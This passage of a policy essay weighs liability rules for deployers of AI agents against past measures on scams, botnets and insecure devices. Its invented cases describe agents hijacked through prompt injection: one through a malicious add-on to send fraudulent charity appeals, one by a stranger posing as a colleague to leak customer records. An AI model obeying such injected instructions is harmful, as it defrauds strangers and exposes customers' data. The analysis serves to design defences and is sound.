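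Banks' costs for preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting rose by £44 million to £56 million a year. On the measured domestic figures, the benefits exceeded the costs by £17 million to £29 million. When the evaluators included international scams and an estimated £18 million fall in scams not yet reported, the result ranged from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. They still think the policy was probably worthwhile because fraud would otherwise have grown. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how much fraud there would have been without the policy.

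Many scams begin on social media or by telephone, and some of the evaluators' interviewees argued that the companies that run these services should share the cost. The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 showing which platforms criminals use to find victims. A bank often sees a scam only when the customer pays, whereas a platform could remove a false advertisement before anyone replies to it.

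### Whether refunds make customers careless

The main objection to compulsory refunds is that people who expect to get their money back will take less care, which economists call moral hazard. If that happened often enough, the rule would increase the fraud it was meant to reduce.

Figures from the PSR (2026) show no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. In the first quarter of 2026, banks rejected about 1,700 claims, or 2%, because the customer had not been careful enough, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). The rejection rate is weak evidence because it depends on how strictly banks apply the standard. A bank may also refund a small claim because disputing it would cost more.

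A survey reported by Frontier Economics is more persuasive. It found that only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and the others can hardly have become careless because of it. Even people who know about it have reasons to be careful, since they may lose £100, their claim may fail, and being deceived is distressing. But the first year's results do not rule out moral hazard later, as more people hear about refunds.

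The rule also shows why it may be acceptable for customers to become somewhat less careful. A customer sees one persuasive message, perhaps for the first time, while a bank sees thousands of payments and can notice that twenty strangers have just paid the same new account. If liability makes the bank use that information, the public may be safer even if a few customers read warnings less closely.

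### Clean-up campaigns after Conficker

Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, let criminals control the infected machines as a network, or botnet. In early 2009 an industry group largely cut the criminals off by taking over the web addresses that the machines contacted for instructions. The machines stayed infected and kept contacting those addresses, which left a record of how many were still infected in each country.

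Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programmes for cleaning up infected computers by 2011, and Finland had run one since 2005. The programmes typically collected reports of infections and passed them to internet providers, who were supposed to tell their customers. Germany's centre also offered free removal tools and a telephone helpline. Clean-up still depended mostly on the computers' owners, who could ignore the warnings.

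Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, compared the spread and decline of Conficker in 62 countries over nearly six years. In a typical country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% each year after its peak. The researchers could not detect any advantage in countries with national programmes. If the programmes had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one they found about half the time.

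The comparison could have missed a modest benefit because only seven countries had programmes. It also puts the German centre at a disadvantage, since much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. Even so, clean-up was slow. Nearly a million computers worldwide were still infected after six years, and in many countries Conficker declined more slowly than use of the old Windows versions it infected. People with infected computers seem to have been less likely than average to replace them.

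Differences in software piracy and in the general development of computing explained most of the variation in how heavily countries were infected at the peak. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their software. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend installing security updates by default, including on unlicensed copies.

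Internet providers may have ignored the reports because the Conficker botnet no longer received commands. That would have been a mistake, since a computer vulnerable to one infection is often vulnerable to others. About 15% of the internet addresses in the records of GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's. Providers reassign addresses, which can inflate this overlap, but it was still 6% when the records were compared day by day.

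### Quarantine for devices infected with Mirai

The Mirai malware, which appeared in 2016, infects devices such as security cameras, video recorders and routers, largely by trying factory-set passwords. Criminals used the infected devices to overwhelm websites with traffic. The devices' owners often did not know, because a hijacked camera usually keeps working, and they bore little of the harm, which fell mainly on the websites. Someone who leaves an agent running at home and never hears from the people it harms is in much the same position.

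*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of two ways of reaching these owners at a European internet provider with several million customers. The researchers randomly assigned infected customers to quarantine, an email only, or no notification for 14 days. Customers in quarantine could reach only 41 websites, including banks, webmail and security companies. When they tried to visit any other page, they saw instructions for removing Mirai. They could restore their connection by filling in a form saying what they had done, but after two further quarantines within 30 days they had to ask the provider's staff.

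| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Sent an email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantined the connection and sent an email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

Email made no detectable difference, and about half of the emailed customers who were interviewed did not remember the email. Of the quarantined customers, 8% were still infected, compared with 26% of those who heard nothing. Customers were assigned at random, so quarantine probably caused the difference, but the groups were small. Of the 40 quarantined customers, 37 were clean, compared with about 30 if they had cleaned up at the same rate as those who heard nothing.

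Restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory, which partly explains why so many devices recovered without help, but not why they stayed clean. In a laboratory, most of the vulnerable devices that were restarted caught Mirai again within an hour. Yet only 5 of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the experiment showed signs of infection in a later five-month period. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference.

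Customers could solve the problem without understanding it. About a third of those in quarantine said they had run antivirus software on a computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. But about 40% disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who received only an email. Unplugging an infected camera works, although the owner can't use it while it's unplugged.

Quarantine also harmed people whose only mistake was buying a badly designed device. Of the 97 customers in the earlier group, 18 said they could not work, and five threatened to leave. Internet providers pay for the staff and risk losing customers, while most of the benefit goes to others. Few providers had adopted quarantine, and Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments might have to make providers liable before more adopt it.

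A larger study supports the idea that a provider's general habits matter. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) followed 342 internet providers in 83 countries from 2016 to 2020. The quarter of providers that had done most to reduce other infections of connected devices had 48% fewer Mirai infections than the quarter that had done least. Closing the network ports through which Mirai spreads had no significant effect. Providers that clean up thoroughly may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the experiment's. Neither study measured displacement, and a criminal who loses access to one camera can search for another anywhere in the world.

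### Britain's ban on default passwords

Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has required manufacturers to give each connected consumer device sold in Britain its own password or let the buyer choose one. They must also give people a way to report security faults and say how long they will supply updates. Importers and shops have duties as well. The regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

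Like the immobiliser rule, the ban requires manufacturers to make the product safer before anyone buys it. It is also a sensible response to Mirai, because owners in the quarantine study often did not know which of their devices was infected, let alone how to change its password.

No published study appears to have measured whether the ban has reduced infections. Any effect would probably be gradual, because the ban covers only new sales and people keep old cameras and routers for years. Newer versions of Mirai also exploit software faults that a good password does not fix. British websites would still be open to attack from devices in countries without such a rule.

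Researchers could compare infections among units of the same model made before and after the change, much as van Ours and Vollaard compared cars. Comparing Britain with other countries would be less reliable because many manufacturers sell the same product everywhere. A British ban could therefore make devices safer abroad too, leaving little difference to measure.

### What the successful measures had in common

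Immobilisers, chip terminals and quarantine all directly limited what an outsider could do. The email to Mirai victims only gave people information, which they could easily forget. The national programmes after Conficker had the same weakness. British refunds worked less directly, by giving banks a financial reason to build better controls.

The party that had to act could also usually protect many people at once. A car maker can fit a million immobilisers more easily than a million owners can each buy one, and a bank can block an account that is collecting money from dozens of victims. Quarantine is a partial exception, because the internet provider could only cut off the connection and the customer still had to find the infected camera. It succeeded because losing the connection made ignoring the problem more inconvenient than dealing with it.

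Legal liability was not always necessary. The European immobiliser rule was a product standard, the chip-card rule was a private contract, and the internet provider used quarantine voluntarily. Only the British refund rule made companies pay victims by law, and its evaluation was the least able to separate the rule's effect from other causes. The strongest evidence in these fields therefore supports requiring or installing a particular safeguard, and is less informative about what would happen if courts simply held somebody responsible for the losses.

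Criminals moved to targets that each safeguard left unprotected. Car thieves turned to older cars, card criminals to websites and scammers to foreign payments. Older cars gradually disappeared from the roads, so the share of cars with immobilisers rose every year. Online shopping and international payments were not going to disappear, which helps explain why a large fall in counterfeit fraud at the till did not reduce card fraud as a whole.

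## Which form of duty fits an unattended agent

A legislature that wanted deployers to guard their agents against outsiders would have to choose a legal form for the duty. It could make deployers pay for harm that their carelessness allows, as American landlords must, or make them pay for all harm, careless or not, and carry insurance against it. It could fine them for leaving an agent unsecured, as Britain fines hauliers for unsecured lorries. Or it could require them to act once someone warns them of a problem, as the EU requires of hosting companies.

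| Rule | What triggers it | The deployer's defence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | An outsider exploits the agent and harms someone to whom the deployer owes a duty of care | The deployer took reasonable care, or care would not have prevented the harm | The deployer if it was careless, otherwise the victim |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | An outsider exploits the agent and harms someone | None based on care | The deployer's insurer up to the policy limit, then the deployer |
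| Civil penalty | An inspector finds an agent running without the required safeguards, even if nobody has exploited it | The safeguards were in place (accredited deployers pay a reduced penalty if something is missing) | The deployer, to the state |
| Notice and safe harbour | The deployer learns that an outsider is probably exploiting the agent | The deployer stopped the agent and reported the incident within a set time | The deployer, for harm after the deadline |

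Under the notice rule, a deployer is treated as knowing of exploitation once a credible complaint reaches its contact address or its own monitoring raises an alert, whether or not anyone reads it. Under the safe harbour, a deployer owes nothing for harm that occurs before the deadline if it had every precaution on an official list in place. Otherwise, it can face a negligence claim for that harm.

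The rules can work together. A British motorist owes damages for careless driving, must carry insurance, and risks a fine for worn tyres even without an accident.

### Negligence and the malfunction doctrine

The argument for negligence starts from the variety of agents. An agent that books meeting rooms needs different precautions from one that pays suppliers, and a negligence rule lets a court ask what a reasonable deployer of the particular agent would have done. Deployers who take that much care are not liable, so the rule gives them a reason to be careful without discouraging them from running useful agents.

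In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence on similar grounds as the main basis for suing companies that develop AI models. These models do so many kinds of work that rules made for products or dangerous activities fit only some of it. Negligence also covers models that a company uses only internally or fails to protect from theft. The article has little about deployers, but two weaknesses that Ramakrishnan identifies in negligence law also affect claims against them.

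Negligence law rarely compensates people who have lost only money. If a poorly tested sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anybody. Ramakrishnan would fill this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. A precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank over an employee's fraud. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud.

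The bank's alleged fault was poor supervision, so the case applies to deployers at least as well as to developers. It would be most useful against a deployer that had already seen its agent obey strangers. But Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty not to enable other people's frauds, because a programming teacher could then face a lawsuit whenever a pupil turned to crime. A hijacked agent falls between these examples, since the agent sends the fraudulent message but an outsider planned the fraud. The deployer is closer to the bank than to the teacher, because it still controls the agent.

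The other weakness is that carelessness is hard to prove. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine that would let a victim take the case to a jury by showing that a model plainly went wrong, without further evidence that the developer was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken care.

The doctrine would need adjusting for deployers. An agent that emails a customer database to a stranger has clearly malfunctioned, but the fault may lie in the model, in its permissions or in both. It would be fairer to presume that the deployer was careless when the agent used a power its job did not require, because the deployer chose to grant that power.

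### Strict liability and the number of agents

The argument for strict liability has four premises.

1. Some attacks will get past any reasonable precaution, and somebody has to bear the loss.
2. The deployer decides whether to run an agent and how many to run, while a stranger decides neither.
3. A deployer that pays for every loss will run an agent only if it is worth more than the harm it can be expected to do.
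4. Compulsory insurance ensures that there is money to pay the victims.

It follows that deployers should pay whether or not they were careless, and that the law should make them insure.

The third premise explains why strict liability affects the number of agents as well as the care deployers take. Even with an approval step, the invented company's agent has a 1% chance each year of costing other people £200,000, an expected loss of £2,000 a year. If the agent is worth only £1,500 a year to the company, it does more harm than good. Under negligence, the company keeps the agent because it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining risk. Under strict liability, it switches the agent off. A company with 40 such agents could impose £80,000 a year in expected losses on other people while taking reasonable care with each agent.

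The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has used this kind of reasoning to argue for strict liability for the developers of advanced AI. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it careless to carry on an activity at all. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk. That is a good answer for a single very dangerous agent, but it works less well for ordinary ones, since a court is unlikely to hold that a company already running 39 of them was careless to add a fortieth.

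A more serious difficulty is that some agents mainly benefit people other than the deployer. A landlord's agent that takes reports of gas leaks at night may be worth far more to the tenants than to the landlord, who might close the service if held liable for every hijacking. Ramakrishnan regards such benefits as a reason to prefer negligence. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, favours strict liability for developers but would have society share the cost in such cases, through subsidies or a compulsory insurance scheme.

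### Deployers who cannot pay

Strict liability also works badly against a deployer with little money. Suppose the company has assets of £80,000, which is the most it can lose however much harm its agent does. The £3,000 approval step lowers the chance of exploitation from 4% to 1%, which saves the company only 3% of £80,000, or £2,400 a year. The company therefore leaves the step out.

Negligence works better here because a company that takes the approval step owes nothing even if an attack succeeds. The step therefore removes the whole 4% risk of losing £80,000, which is worth £3,200 a year, so the company pays for it. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about developers with an example in which one way of releasing a model risks a trillion dollars of damage and another risks five trillion. If either amount would bankrupt the developer, strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer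 release. But the advantage of negligence is limited, because the company with £80,000 would skip the approval step under both rules if it cost £4,000.

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem. An insurer that covered the full £200,000 would expect to pay out £8,000 a year without the approval step and £2,000 with it. If premiums matched those figures, the company would save £6,000 a year in premiums by spending £3,000 on the approval step. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and compare it with car insurance. They suggest tying premiums to safety standards and certification.

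This depends on the insurer knowing whether the approval step is on. A deployer can change an agent's permissions in a minute, at any time after the insurer has set the premium. Some deployers would also ignore the requirement to insure, as some drivers do. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund could help people harmed by an agent whose deployer nobody can identify.

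### What insurers covered and excluded in 2026

A duty to insure achieves little if nobody sells the coverage. In 2026, some insurers were launching policies for AI agents while others were removing coverage of AI from their existing policies.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 commercial insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They claimed to cover the threat in about 53% of those and excluded it in about 20%. In the remaining 27% or so, whether they covered it was unclear, usually because the policy was written before insurers considered AI. The researchers relied largely on insurers' public statements, including marketing, and expect that the actual contracts provide less cover.

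The broadest cover for agents came from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers a $50 million liability policy linked to its own safety standard. Auditors try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, and the price of the policy reflects the results (Fortune, 2025). The policy could cover, for example, losses from a sales agent accidentally exposing customers' personal information. A rival, Testudo, began writing policies in January 2026, and in March HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small businesses. Leung and colleagues studied commercial insurance, so their catalogue does not show what a private person could buy.

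AI exclusions spread over the same months. In January the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wordings for the industry, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reported that commercial insurers had moved from discussing such exclusions to using them. The American insurer W. R. Berkley had filed a much broader one in late 2025. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, and that most businesses had not checked whether theirs had changed. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad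 exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

Cyber insurers were more accommodating. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported that most were clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. But cyber policies are usually written for security events such as break-ins, and an agent can cause a loss using access its deployer deliberately gave it. If a stranger talks an agent into sending a file, the insurer could argue that no break-in took place. Leung and colleagues likewise found it unclear whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access to a computer system.

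Insurers also have few past claims to set prices from, and many losses could occur at once. Car insurance works because one driver's crash rarely causes another's. But if an outsider finds a trick that works on a widely used model, thousands of policyholders could have claims in the same week. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers this accumulated risk, and consider it the one truly new problem in insuring AI. The British government dealt with a similar problem in terrorism insurance in 1993 by agreeing to guarantee a pool of insurers. A legislature that made insurance compulsory for agents might have to do the same.

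### A penalty for leaving an agent unsecured

Victims can recover damages only from deployers they can find, while an inspector can act before anyone is harmed. Police pressure on landlords in San Diego suggested that a deployer may also respond more to a modest penalty it expects soon than to a large lawsuit that may never come. These points support a civil penalty, and a discount for accredited deployers gives them a reason to accept regular checks.

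The inspector would first have to find the agents. Lorries bound for England pass through a handful of ports, but agents don't pass through any similar checkpoint. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already scans British internet addresses for vulnerable systems, and a similar scan could find agents with exposed control panels. But it couldn't show whether an agent that answers customers' questions can also open the finance folder. Providers could check permissions automatically on their own platforms, but they might be reluctant to report paying customers. The regulator would probably fine the deployers that were easiest to find, including those that had reported themselves.

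A penalty also does nothing for victims, because the money goes to the state.

### Reporting without punishment

The argument for the notice rule is that no deployer can stop every attack, that many attacks do more harm the longer they run, and that deployers will not look hard for attacks if finding one gets them into trouble. The law should therefore require deployers to stop attacks quickly, and it should make reporting safe. However, the rule cannot prevent harm that takes only seconds.

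Ramakrishnan describes how liability can discourage companies from investigating their own risks, because test results and internal warnings help claimants prove what caused the harm and what the company knew. As one remedy, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that injured someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident.

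Deployers have a similar reason to keep poor logs, which make it hard to connect an agent with a fraud. Strict liability does little to change this, because good records give the deployer no defence and may help victims identify it. Under negligence, a court could treat the lack of logs as carelessness. Herbosch also thinks that keeping logs may already be part of a deployer's duty, since a deployer that has not monitored its agent will struggle to show that it was diligent.

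Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to a confidential system that NASA runs. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the breach involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for agents could stop regulators from fining deployers for incidents they report promptly, and stop claimants from using the report in court. The rule should not protect the underlying logs, or a deployer could make damaging evidence unusable by attaching it to a report.

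### How a list of precautions ages

A safe harbour tells deployers in advance what they have to do, which is most valuable to those who cannot afford lawyers. But attackers can change their methods while the list of requirements stays the same.

A list written in early 2025 might have told users to approve each tool before their agent could use it. That April, Invariant Labs demonstrated that a tool could change its own description after installation, which would have defeated this precaution. A user who had followed the list would have been open to the attack but immune from liability for it. The list would have given that user no legal reason to add a better precaution, and attackers could have read it too.

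Lists can also preserve advice that experts have abandoned. The American standards agency NIST recommended in 2017 that organisations stop making people change their passwords at regular intervals, but many continued for years because their own rules or customer contracts required it.

Ohio tried to avoid this problem with a 2018 law that gives businesses a defence to certain claims over data breaches if they follow a recognised security framework. When the framework changes, businesses have a year to comply. A year is reasonable for a company's network but probably too long for agents.

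Careful wording can keep a list of required precautions useful for longer. Requiring a person's approval before the agent pays a new recipient helps whichever trick an outsider tries, while a requirement to filter out particular suspicious phrases may be useless within weeks. Legislators could also give each list an expiry date, or have courts presume that a deployer who complied took due care unless the victim shows that the deployer knew of a newer danger.

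### A hobbyist's agent defrauds strangers

In this invented case, a hobbyist runs an agent at home to manage a personal email account. On Friday night an outsider takes it over through a malicious add-on, and over the weekend it asks 600 strangers to donate to a fake charity. Thirty of them send £400 each, £12,000 in all. One recipient complains by email on Saturday morning. The hobbyist reads the complaint on Sunday evening and switches the agent off. The hobbyist has savings of £3,000, and nobody can find the outsider.

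Under negligence law, the strangers would probably bear the loss, although in Britain their banks would normally have to refund most of it. The strangers lost only money and had no dealings with the hobbyist, so a court might find that the hobbyist owed them no duty. Few hobbyists would act differently because of such a remote risk of liability, or volunteer a report that could only help a claimant.

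Under strict liability, the insurer would pay the £12,000. The hobbyist would have to report the incident to the insurer to make a claim, so at least one organisation would hear of it. The insurer might also have prevented most of the harm by requiring a daily limit on emails to new addresses. But a hobbyist who saw the premium might give up the agent or run it uninsured. Without insurance or a compensation fund, the victims could share at most £3,000.

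A civil penalty would be unlikely to reach the hobbyist, since no inspector visits home computers and reporting the incident would amount to confessing. The victims would receive nothing even if the hobbyist were fined. The rule could still do some good if the software's makers chose safer defaults to protect their users from fines.

Under the notice rule, what the hobbyist owes depends on when the time limit starts. If the law allows 24 hours from the arrival of the complaint, the hobbyist missed the deadline by several hours and must repay anyone who donated after it. With five late donors, that would be £2,000. This seems harsh, especially as the agent managed the inbox and could have filed the complaint away before the hobbyist saw it. For private users, it would be fairer to start the time limit when they read the complaint. The hobbyist would then owe nothing for the late donations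 and would have good reason to report the add-on, which might protect other people who had installed it. For harm before the deadline, either the safe harbour would protect the hobbyist or the hobbyist would face the same weak negligence claim as before.

### A firm's agent releases customers' records

In the second case, a firm's service agent answers customers by chat. The agent needs to see only the account of the customer who is writing, but the firm has given it access to the whole database. In a four-minute conversation, a stranger claims to be a new colleague preparing an audit and persuades the agent to send the records of 5,000 customers.

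The customers have a much better negligence claim than the strangers in the first case. The firm had accepted responsibility for their data, and narrower access would have limited the loss to a single record. But each customer's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit unless many can sue together. A firm that expected such a claim would probably have narrowed the access, since doing so costs little. Negligence law alone would give the firm no reason to announce the leak, but European data-protection law would normally require it to report the leak within 72 hours and to justify its security.

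Under strict liability, customers would not have to prove that the firm was careless. The firm would have little added incentive to narrow the agent's access, because negligence liability already gives it a good reason to do so. If the compulsory policy expressly covered an agent that outsiders had persuaded to misuse its own access, the insurer would pay and would learn of the incident from the claim. Under an ordinary cyber policy, the firm and its insurer might spend months arguing over whether anyone had broken in.

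The civil penalty is most likely to work in this case. An auditor reviewing the firm for accreditation could have noticed the excessive access before the stranger did. If nobody checked in time, the firm would pay a fine, but the customers would receive none of it. The firm might also keep quiet about the leak, unless the penalty rules protected those who report or another law required disclosure.

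A duty to stop the agent would come too late to save the records. Prompt reporting would still help customers, who could change their passwords and watch for fraud. Who pays would depend on the safe-harbour list. If the list required deployers to limit each agent to the data its task needs, the firm would fall outside the safe harbour and face a negligence claim. If the list included only logs, spending limits and a well-tested model, the firm could comply with every item and owe nothing, even though it had not limited the agent's access to data, which was the most useful precaution.

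### Permissions and size

The two cases suggest that one rule for every deployer would be a mistake. A deployer's size is a poor guide to how much harm its agent could do, although legislators often exempt small businesses because size is easy to measure and large firms can spread the cost of compliance. For example, a self-employed bookkeeper's agent may be able to empty twenty clients' accounts, while a bank's agent may only reserve desks.

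An agent's permissions are a better guide. Leung and colleagues discuss the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent that can read private data, take in material from outsiders and send information out. Any agent with all three abilities is open to data theft through prompt injection, and the dependable remedy is to remove one. Leung and colleagues think deployers should do this before relying on insurance, and that insurers should ask about it before offering cover.

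The firm's agent had all three. But the trifecta is a test for data theft and would miss some other harms. The hobbyist's agent could have sent its fraudulent appeals without reading any private data. A legal test would also have to cover whether the agent can contact strangers, spend money or delete things.

A legislature could require deployers of agents that can contact strangers to take listed precautions and respond to notices, make insurance compulsory for agents that control large payments or thousands of records, and leave all other agents to ordinary negligence law. A deployer's size could still determine how much paperwork it has to produce and how large a penalty it faces. However, permissions change. An employee might move an agent into the insured category by connecting it to one more folder, so the software would have to warn the deployer when that happened.

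### Recourse against the provider

When a deployer compensates a victim, its provider may be partly at fault. Herbosch considers how to divide the loss between developers and deployers, focusing mainly on an agent's own errors. Herbosch argues that people who never chose to deal with the agent, such as a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car, should be able to claim against both. The developer should be strictly liable in most cases. The deployer's duty should be stricter the more freely it chose to rely on the agent and the better it understood the risks. A doctor who uses a simple, well-documented tool to classify scans would face something close to strict liability, while someone relying on a self-driving car, which can go wrong in too many ways to foresee, would face a lower standard.

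By that reasoning, the firm with the service agent should owe a heavier duty than the hobbyist, since it could easily have understood the risks of giving the agent access to the whole database. Deployers might avoid learning about risks to keep their duty light. Courts could prevent this by treating deployers as knowing about any risk the provider warned them of, whether or not they read the warning. Developers would then also have a reason to write clear warnings.

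Herbosch would not let a deployer recover from the developer when the deployer's own carelessness caused the harm. That is reasonable if the model worked as well as anyone could expect. When both are at fault, Herbosch's other suggestion, reducing the developer's liability in proportion to the deployer's responsibility, is better. Suppose the leaked records cost the firm £1 million, and a court attributes 70% of the loss to the excessive access and 30% to a weakness in the model. The firm should recover £300,000 from the developer, who would pay nothing for the weakness under a complete bar.

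The firm would have to prove that the model was weak, which it could do by replaying the stranger's messages to this model and comparable ones. If the messages fooled this model in 60 of 100 attempts but the others in only two or three, the provider would have to explain the difference. If they fooled every model about equally often, the firm's choice of permissions would look like the main problem. The test works only if the firm kept the full conversation and the provider still has the version of the model the agent used.

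Contracts may limit even a well-proved claim. Software suppliers often cap their liability to business customers, sometimes at the fees paid in the past year, although English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms. The hobbyist would be even worse off if volunteers had written the agent's software and given it away, because there might be no company to claim against.

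Insurance could make recourse more practical. An insurer that pays a firm's claim can usually take over the firm's rights against others at fault. An insurer with a thousand similar claims could notice that most involved the same model, and would have enough money at stake to sue the provider. But it could not recover more than the firm could have, so a valid liability cap in the firm's contract with the provider would also bind the insurer.
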